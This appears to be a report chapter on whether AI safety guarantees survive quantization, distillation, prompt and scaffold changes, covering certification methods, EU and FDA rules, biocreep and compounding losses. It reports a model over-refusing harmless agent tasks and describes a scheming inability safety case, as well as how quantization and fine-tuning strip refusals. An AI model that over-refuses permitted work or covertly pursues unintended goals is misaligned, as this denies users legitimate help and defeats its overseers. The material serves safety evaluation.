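Certifying a single network on 500 images can take hours. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, found a shortcut for networks that an engineer has quantized or *pruned*, which means deleting the least important weights. They run the same noisy images through the new network and count how often its label differs from the old one. If the two networks disagree on at most a share $\zeta$ of the copies, the new one must still give the old label on at least $p_A - \zeta$ of them. Its certificate is therefore

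$$R' = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A - \zeta).$$

With a disagreement of 1%, the radius in the example shrinks from 1.28 to 1.23.

This saves work because a proportion near zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near 50%. To get within half a percentage point at 99% confidence, a tester needs 41,500 samples if the true proportion is 5% and 216,900 if it is 50%. For 8-bit copies of two image networks, the upper bound on disagreement averaged 0.9% for one and 0.6% for the other. The method was up to 4.1 times as fast as starting over. However, the old estimate and the new one can each be wrong, so their permitted chances of error add up.

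*Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) prepares a network for compression during training. At each step, the method computes the loss for the full network and for several compressed versions, then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Each version's loss combines ordinary accuracy with a measure of how much small changes to the input could alter the output. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with the most damaging small change to the weights that it can find. This is a reasonable substitute because rounding moves a weight by at most half the gap between permitted values. Training this way makes a compressed network easier to certify, but someone still has to verify the version that is deployed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead compute regions of weight space with a proof that covers every network inside them.

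Both methods certify that small changes to an input don't change its label, which is very different from certifying that a chat model will refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak can reword a request completely, so the change may not be small. A chat model also writes open-ended text instead of picking from a fixed list of labels. Even a stable answer can be wrong, as when a model consistently explains how to commit fraud.

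The counting argument does carry over to violation rates, but it wouldn't help the retailer. An agent's new rate can't exceed its old rate plus the share of conversations in which only the new version breaks a rule. Ten violations in 2,000 conversations show, at 95% confidence, that the old rate was below about 0.85%, which leaves 0.15 percentage points for new violations under the 1% limit. To show that new violations are rarer than that, the retailer would need about 2,000 conversations with none. The new version could pass a fresh test of the same size with up to 12 violations.

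### Arguing that an update is still safe

Without a theorem, a reviewer can still reuse the structure of the old argument. Lee and colleagues offer a template for this, the *continuous-evolution pattern*. Its main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Four things support it:

- The team followed a formal procedure for making the change, which includes a way to reverse it.
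- The new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety benchmarks compared with the old one.
- Safety measurements from continuous monitoring stay within limits that the team declared in advance.
- Records show who checked and approved the updated case.

The second item is too weak, because a small test can easily miss a decline. A noninferiority test would fix this. Lee and colleagues use one in another of their templates, for systems whose correct answers nobody knows.

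Their case study uses that other template, so it provides no evidence on how well the continuous-evolution pattern works. In it, a government office replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders with GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic tenders, the two reviewers' assessments were inconsistent 2.8% of the time with the AI and 3.0% without it. If these are shares of tenders, the difference is less than half a tender. The rates also measure only agreement, and two reviewers can agree on a wrong score.

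Some safety claims survive optimization better than others. An *inability* claim holds that a model can't do serious harm even if it tries. Quantization and distillation usually make a model less capable, so they seldom threaten this claim, but a better scaffold can overturn it. Any of the four steps can undermine a claim that a model will refuse harmful requests. Lee and colleagues give trained refusals as an example of an intrinsic limit on what a system can do, but this is risky because, as Chen and colleagues showed, a handful of training examples during quantization can remove most of a model's resistance to harmful requests. A safety case should therefore provide new evidence for refusals after each change.

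### How long a safety case stays valid

Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that covers *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both great skill at stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside team's attempt to check that safety case. One problem was that the case didn't define the system it covered, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. Without a definition, nobody can decide whether a new scaffold falls outside the case.

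The reviewers also looked for an expiry date in the safety case. According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below an "alert threshold" for a dangerous capability, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before its next regular round of tests will too. This worries the reviewers because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so the company is working to add abilities that the safety case depends on the model lacking. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state how long it is valid and which observed behavior would end it sooner.

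They also challenged the premise that severe harm requires stealth, citing two software updates. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases nobody hid anything, and one bad change to an already trusted system got through ordinary controls. The same could happen with an automated optimization step.

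The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, and they couldn't determine whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. Some of the missing details may exist in internal documents, but an outside reviewer has to decide from what the developer provides.

### Substantial modification under EU law

The European Union's AI Act will make some re-certification compulsory. It requires a *conformity assessment* for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants or supports medical decisions. The assessment checks a system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself.

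According to Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. (The paper appeared in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft support.) The European Commission's *Article 43* page confirms that such a change requires a new assessment, with an exception for systems that continue to learn in use if the provider determined and documented the changes in advance.

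The official texts differ slightly. The definition covers a change that affects compliance, whereas the European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to one that *may* affect it, such as a new software architecture. The second wording is stricter, because a provider who hasn't tested a distilled model can hardly rule out an effect on compliance.

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. Other cases are harder:

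- The retailer periodically retrains the software on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its accuracy for different groups.
- The retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings page, without changing any code.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

To settle such cases, Schnurr proposes that official guidelines list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks. The list includes distillation, agent scaffolding, system prompts that unlock new capabilities, and changes to filters or guardrails, but it doesn't explicitly include quantization. Article 96 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, and they were still in preparation in June 2026.

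Under the EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr expects to inform the AI Act, a provider reassessing a modified product doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. This works well for a machine with separable parts, but quantization changes nearly every weight in a model, so a provider would struggle to name a behavior that the change can't affect.

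None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only after "significant changes in their designs", although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such changes. An optimization step after the deadline could therefore bring an older system under the rules. This gives companies a reason to leave old systems alone or to describe their changes as minor.

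The furniture retailer's customer-service agent probably isn't a high-risk system. Its 1% limit comes from the company's own reviewer, and EU law wouldn't require a new assessment for any of the four steps.

### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The EU has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, the large models on which other companies build products. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run starts, explicitly including distillation and quantization, is part of the same model's life. Quantizing it therefore does not create a new model. If the model poses a *systemic risk*, however, the provider has to keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life, including before key decisions.

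According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation that trained the original model. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the company doesn't know how much computation trained the original, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields.

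Quantization can't realistically reach these numbers. Wee and colleagues' method took 26 minutes on one A100 processor, which performs at most about $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision. That makes at most $4.9 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and the lower of the two fallback thresholds is about 68,000 times as high. Prompt compilation and scaffold tuning don't train the model, so they use no training computation. Distillation could exceed the threshold only with a very large amount of training. If a developer originally trained the student on 15 trillion tokens, the supplier would have to train it on about five trillion more.

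The threshold doesn't show whether a system has lost its safety behavior, which can happen after ten training examples or the deletion of one function call. It may still be a sensible way to find companies that have in effect built a new model. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

### Approving a class of changes in advance

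The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles frequent updates differently. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed it to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The agency's guidance for AI software, finalized in December 2024, recommends three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol with acceptance criteria for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

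The EU's exception for planned changes could work similarly, but with less outside scrutiny where providers assess themselves. As Schnurr points out, providers can choose how broadly to write the first assessment, and a broad one leaves fewer changes that require a new assessment.

A plan for the furniture retailer might include the following terms:

- **Permitted changes:** 4-bit or 8-bit quantization by two named methods, and new prompt wording outside the paragraphs on refunds and privacy.
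- **Acceptance criteria:** at most 12 violations in 2,000 fresh conversations, no severe violation, and a rise in over-refusal of less than one percentage point at 95% confidence.
- **Failed candidates:** the old version stays in service, and the team records the failure.
- **Changes that need a full review:** a new base model, a new tool, or any edit to the payment service.

Such a plan lets people make most of the safety argument when nobody is waiting to release a product. Its weakness is that the people who write it have to foresee how a permitted change could do harm.

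### What developers re-test

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's current process. The company prepares safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These reviews catch a loss of safety only if the step that causes it happens before the review. If an engineer quantizes a model after the release review, the quantized model goes unreviewed unless the company treats it as a new release.

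Google DeepMind's alert thresholds have a different limitation, because they are designed to detect new dangerous capabilities. An optimization step that makes a model smaller and weakens its refusals would normally move the model further below such a threshold, and so would not trigger an alert.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Status in December 2026 | Would the retailer's four steps set it off? |
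|---|---|---|---|
| EU substantial modification | An unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or purpose | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Possibly, but only if the agent were high-risk |
| EU compute threshold | A modification by another company that uses over a third of the original training computation | In force | No, unless the distillation were enormous |
| FDA change control plan | A change to a medical device that falls outside the approved plan | In force | No, because the agent isn't a medical device |
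| OpenAI's stage reviews | A model's move to staff use or to release | Company policy | Only if the company treated the result as a new release |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | A dangerous capability found in regular testing | Company policy, as of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | Unlikely, except through a much better scaffold |

The retailer's agent could therefore go through all four steps without any of these triggers requiring a new safety test.

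### Weekly changes and slow reviews

A thorough review takes far longer than an automated change. The outside review of Google DeepMind's case took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. A company that changed its system every week and wanted a review like that each time would need about 17 full-time reviewers. By the time each review finished, the system would have changed about 12 more times.

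Reviewers could save time by reusing old evidence, but it's hard to know when that is safe. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies small programs that guide where a model looks on a screen before it clicks. When the model changes, an engineer has to decide whether each program is still useful. Running everything again takes two to four model calls per task. A method called replay takes one call, which shows the new model the screen regions that the old model picked.

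In two changes between Claude models, replay led to decisions at least as good as those from the more expensive partial retests in the main comparison. In three of four settings, no choice could have been better than keeping the old decision. But none of the programs clearly went from helpful to harmful or back when the model changed, so the experiment couldn't show whether replay would catch such a reversal. Similarly, ten harmless updates don't show that a company can do without its safety tests. Zhang and colleagues also measured only usefulness.

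The effect on accuracy depended more on the kind of task than on the model. The same programs raised accuracy by 10 to 18 percentage points on one set of applications. On another set, they either had no effect or lowered it by up to 10 points. A certificate should therefore lapse when the use changes, even if the artifact stays the same.

Another way to keep up is to approve the process that produces the versions. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, call a complete training setup a *recipe* and ask how often a run of it produces a bad model. They trained detectors for made-up answers with 36 recipes, running each 59 times. If none of 59 runs fails, the true failure rate is below 5% at 95% confidence. Most runs of one recipe were about 97% accurate, but roughly one in five fell below the required level, and some did little better than guessing. The recipes' average scores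 often hid such failures.

Developers don't publish this information. None of the 300 model descriptions that Choi and colleagues sampled on the sharing site Hugging Face gave a failure rate, and only three reported more than one training run. The omission can be dangerous when the model is a safeguard, because a failed detector may flag nothing, which looks the same as finding nothing wrong.

Even when a recipe has been approved, each model it produces still needs to be checked. If 5% of runs fail and a company retrains every week, the chance of at least one failed model in a year is $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93%. New training data also make it a new recipe, which may have a quite different failure rate. It is therefore best to have a person review the recipe and the acceptance criteria, perhaps once a year, and an automated test check each model before release.

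### When somebody else makes the change

In the retailer's case, a supplier distilled the model and a hosting company quantized it. Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on that role's duties. This assigns those duties to the company that knows what it changed, but that company may not know the change is substantial if it has never seen the original safety case.

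When a hosting company quantizes somebody else's general-purpose model, these rules may not require either the host or the original provider to test whether the quantized copy still refuses harmful requests. The host stays far below the compute threshold, so it doesn't become a provider. The original provider may have no duty either, because the Commission's guidelines count a change as part of the original model's life only if that provider makes or commissions it. Contracts or other laws may require this test, but the customer shouldn't assume that they do.

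A change to one AI system can also make it less safe in combination with another that hasn't changed, even when each stays within its own approval. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterward. The second raises an alarm sooner for patients the first rated high-risk. The first system's vendor recalibrates it under a pre-approved change plan, which makes its estimates more accurate. But the second system's alarms depended on the old ratings, so they may now come too late for some patients.

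The company that serves the customers is usually the only one that can test the whole combination. The retailer should therefore require its suppliers to announce every change, identify the exact files, hand over their test results and keep the previous version available. It should also run its own 2,000 conversations before switching. If a supplier won't agree to announce changes, the retailer can't know when its approval has lapsed, so it will have to repeat the tests on a fixed schedule.

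## Chains of steps: whether small losses add up

The retailer's agent went through four optimization steps, mostly carried out by different teams. Even if each team had tested its own change and found only a small, acceptable loss of safety, the finished agent could still be much less safe than the approved one.

### Exact rules and tolerances

An exact rule, such as the $200 refund limit in the payment service, survives any number of steps if each step preserves it.

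Small permitted losses can add up, however. Take the chance constraint, with at most 5% of prompts allowed to rise in loss by more than 0.1 at each step. With $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\pi_k$ for the model after step $k$, a prompt's total rise is the sum of its rises at each step:

$$\log \pi_0(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_4(y_i \mid x_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \big[\log \pi_{k-1}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_k(y_i \mid x_i)\big].$$

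A different 5% of prompts may exceed the 0.1 limit at each of the four steps, so up to 20% may exceed it at least once. The other prompts worsen by at most 0.1 per step, or 0.4 in total. The chain is therefore guaranteed only to keep the share of prompts that worsen by more than 0.4 to at most 20%, with no limit on how much those prompts worsen. A rise of 0.4 lowers the probability of a safe reply from 0.9 to 0.6.

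The chain can even fail the original test on every prompt. If each prompt rises by 0.09 at each of four steps, no single rise exceeds 0.1, but every prompt rises by 0.36 in total.

| Limit at each step | Guarantee after four steps |
|---|---|
| A structural rule holds | The rule holds |
| No negative flips | No negative flips |
| Negative flips in at most 2% of cases | Negative flips in at most 8% |
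| Average rise in loss of at most 0.1 | Average rise of at most 0.4 |
| At most 5% of prompts rise by more than 0.1 | At most 20% rise by more than 0.4 |
| Each version's violation rate is at most 1% | Violation rate of at most 1% |

The limit on the violation rate applies to each version by itself, not to the change between versions, so it doesn't loosen as steps accumulate. The chance of a statistical error does add up. If each of four tests has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad version, the chance of at least one such mistake can be as high as 20%.

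These are worst cases, and a later step may damage the same prompts again or repair them. To keep the original guarantee for the whole chain, an engineer could divide both of its limits by four, allowing at most 1.25% of prompts to rise by more than 0.025 at each step. It's simpler to compare the last version directly with the first.

### Two changes that are harmless only on their own

The sums above require each step to start from the version that the previous step produced. Teams that work in parallel often test against the original instead. Suppose the prompt compiler and the scaffold tuner both do this, and that the rates of unapproved refunds are as follows:

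| | With the refund check | Without the refund check |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Shorter prompt | 0.5% | 5% |

Each change alone adds 0.45 percentage points, so the teams might expect a rate of 0.95% with both, just under the 1% limit. The actual rate is 5%, because the refund paragraph and the refund check each largely made up for the other's absence. If the scaffold team had tested with the shorter prompt already in place, it would have seen the rate rise from 0.5% to 5%.

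The sums also assume one fixed distribution of prompts. Changing the system prompt or scaffold can break this assumption even if customers ask the same things, because the model receives different text. If the hosting company tested its 4-bit model with the old system prompt, it measured the model on inputs that no longer occur. A scaffold that splits a request into parts makes the mismatch worse.

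The remedy is to keep the customers' requests fixed and run the complete agent on them. This is imperfect for long conversations, because a customer's second message depends on the agent's first reply. If a new prompt sends fewer difficult cases to human staff, the mix of requests also changes, so both versions have to run on a new sample.

### Comparing each release with the last one

Losses can also add up over successive releases. Suppose the approved agent refuses 950 of 1,000 fraud requests, and a release passes if the data rule out a fall in the refusal rate of more than two percentage points at 95% confidence. In each release, 15 requests change from refused to answered and five change from answered to refused. No request changes twice.

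| Release | Requests refused | Largest plausible fall since the last release | Largest plausible fall since approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 940 | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 2 | 930 | 1.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 920 | 1.7 points | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 910 | 1.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 5 | 900 | 1.7 points | 6.6 points |

If each new release is compared with the latest one before it (a *rolling reference*), all five releases pass, and the agent ends up helping with twice as many fraud requests. The second release fails if the comparison is always with the approved version (a *fixed reference*).

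Medical researchers call this drift *biocreep*. A treatment that passes a noninferiority trial may become the standard for the next trial. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises this concern about stents and valves that manufacturers test only against the previous generation. Testing software against the last release is much like this.

It is less clear how often biocreep happens. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) simulated 174 trials using their real margins and sample sizes. When they assumed that 69% of the treatments entering such trials are worse than the standard, a treatment that passed a typical trial still had a 56% chance of being worse. When they assumed 50%, the chance averaged 36%. If an optimizer ignores safety, a high share of its candidates may be less safe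 than the current system, and passing a test would then be weaker evidence that a candidate is as safe.

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) found that biocreep was rare in their simulations unless the effect of the standard treatment changed between trials. The retailer could face the same problem if fraudsters learn new jailbreaks, because the old version would then refuse less often than it used to, and "no worse than the old version" would become an easier standard to meet.

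In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated updates to a diagnostic program and showed that a fixed reference has a drawback too. They measured the share of sick patients the program detected and the share of healthy ones it cleared, with a margin of five points on each.

- **Gradual decline.** Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between them. Both measures started near 79%. They ended near 72% with a rolling reference and 78% with a fixed one.
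- **Improvement, then ups and downs.** Both measures started near 70%. They ended near 80% with a rolling reference and 75% with a fixed one, which let the program lose much of what it had gained.

The policy that compared each update with every version approved so far did well in both cases, ending near 78% and 80%, though it approved large improvements somewhat more slowly. Feng and colleagues also assumed a constant patient population. They doubt that any automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates, and they suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years.

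The retailer should therefore keep the approved version working and run it alongside the best later version and the new candidate on the same fresh conversations. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* similarly avoids biocreep by testing every length of treatment in a single trial.

### Quantization and random sampling

No published study appears to measure one system's safety after each step as it goes through distillation, quantization, prompt compilation and scaffold tuning. Researchers have, however, studied some pairs of changes.

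The largest such experiment combined quantization with *sampling temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. A scaffold tuner may change this setting. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six judge models labeled about 322,000 replies.

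At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed level or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3-3B, initially the least safe model, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal also computed an index of whether the two changes did more damage together than their separate effects would predict. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so the effects mostly did not compound.

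One possible reason is that rounding and temperature can both make a model's next-token probabilities flatter or more sharply peaked, so one can partly offset the other. *TempQuant* (2026) uses this to recover some of the accuracy lost to rounding.

At a temperature of 1, Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53%, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. A single reply per prompt would then be a poor guide to how the model usually responds. The effect of temperature also depends on the model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always made the Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral-based ones.

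### Fine-tuning, distillation and rounding

Rounding can also undo most of an earlier step. *Unlearning* is fine-tuning that tries to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as private data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied several unlearning methods to models trained on news articles and the Harry Potter books. With methods that also protect the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before 4-bit quantization and 83% after it.

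Quantization can undo unlearning because unlearning methods change each weight very little, to avoid damaging the model. If the permitted values are 0.05 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.17 to 0.16, both round to 0.15. The quantized model is then nearly the same as one that never went through unlearning. Larger changes survive rounding better, but they do more harm to the model's other abilities.

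Unlearning differs from training a model to refuse, and most of Prasad and Pal's models kept their refusals when quantized to 4 bits. But a small late correction, such as extra training against one new jailbreak, could vanish in the same way. Rounding might also erase a small harmful change, and *Q-realign* deliberately uses the quantizer to repair earlier damage.

Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, tested the reverse order, quantizing Llama-2-7B-Chat before fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples produced an attack success rate of 89.4% in the full-precision model and 83.7% in the quantized copy. Both rates are so high that a combined effect would be hard to detect. Correcting the weights afterward with SafeLoRA brought both down to 0.2%.

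For distillation followed by quantization, the evidence comes from experiments that tested each step separately. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 51% for a distilled model with 7 billion weights, much higher than the rate for the model it started from. Quantization slightly improved the jailbreak resistance of ordinary Qwen2.5 models. These results can't be added together to predict how quantization would affect a distilled model, because its effects vary between models. Quantization made SmolLM3-3B much less safe but left most of Prasad and Pal's other models no worse.

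The closest available sequence is pruning followed by recovery training, in which the pruned model learns from the original. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), pruning cut the refusal of unsafe prompts from between 66% and 97%, depending on the model family, to between 29% and 51%. What happened next depended on the training data:

| Qwen model | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
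|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 97% | 51% |
| Recovery training without safety data | 50% | 6% |

Recovery training that included safety data brought back the original behavior, including the refusal of half of all harmless prompts. A later step can restore behavior that an earlier step lost, but the engineer has to include that behavior in the later step's training data.

### Prompts and scaffolds on a different model

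If the supplier later delivers a new student model, the retailer's compiled prompt will no longer suit it. *AEGIS* (2025) shows how much this can matter for a safety prompt. It optimized an attack-detection prompt using GPT-4.1-mini, then gave the same prompt to other models.

| Model | Attacks detected, first prompt | Attacks detected, optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (used in the search) | 8% | 84% |
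| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 39% |

The prompt helped every model, but a company that moved from the mini model to the cheaper nano model would lose most of its protection.

A scaffold optimized for one model can also do harm when transferred to another. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, used software to improve a safety scaffold around Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku refused 78% of the harmless agent tasks in their test, so the software added instructions to refuse less. GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this problem, and in the same scaffold the instructions mainly made it more permissive. Its success rate on harmful requests rose from 1.3% without the scaffold to 10.7% with it, while successful attacks through text hidden in documents fell from 24% to 16%.

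Over all 150 test items, the scaffold fixed four failures and caused ten new ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Khan and colleagues still changed their process to reject any update that raised harm on either model. On 290 fresh items, a later version of the scaffold made neither model measurably less safe.

Some scaffolds transfer well to other models. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) developed one with GPT-4o-mini and ran it unchanged on a Qwen3.5 model, where it cut the attack success rate from 32.1% to 0.9% and slightly improved task performance under attack. Results for ordinary task success are also mixed. A scaffold in *MemoHarness* (2026) helped all six other models that ran it, but one in *Reinforcement Building* (2026) lowered another model's success rate by 12 points.

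*HarnessRisk* (2026) found that changing the scaffold could change the same model's attack success rate more than fourfold, and that the safest model differed between scaffolds. A reviewer therefore has to test the combination of model and scaffold that customers will use.

### Which steps should come last

Engineers have studied the order of compression steps mostly to preserve accuracy. According to *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026), earlier work on image networks puts distillation first and quantization near the end. *Prune-Quantize-Distill* (2026) instead ends with distillation to repair the compressed network. Neither recommendation is based on measurements of refusals.

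For safety, it makes sense to finish changing the weights before compiling the prompt, and to run the compiler on the 4-bit model that customers will use. Otherwise the compiler fits the prompt to a model that nobody deploys. Any extra safety training should either come after quantization or be tested at 4 bits, because rounding may erase it. The full regression suite should run last. Kadadekar also warns against checking quality first and postponing safety tests for builds that do well, since some of those builds have lost their refusals.

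When an earlier step changes, the later ones may no longer fit:

| What changes | Later work to reconsider | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| The student model | Quantization, prompt and scaffold | Run again |
| The quantization format | Prompt and scaffold | Run again |
| The prompt | Scaffold | Run again |
| The scaffold | Prompts for any model calls that changed | Run again |

The retailer has to repeat the behavior tests, but not every search. If the complete agent passes with a new student and the old prompt, the retailer can keep that prompt.

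It also helps to save the version that each step produces. If the finished agent fails, engineers can rerun the failed conversations on the version from halfway through the chain, after quantization, and then on one more version to find the step where the failure first appears. That step may be only part of the cause. In the refund example, this search would identify the scaffold tuner, but restoring either the old refund paragraph or the refund check would bring the rate back down to 0.5%.
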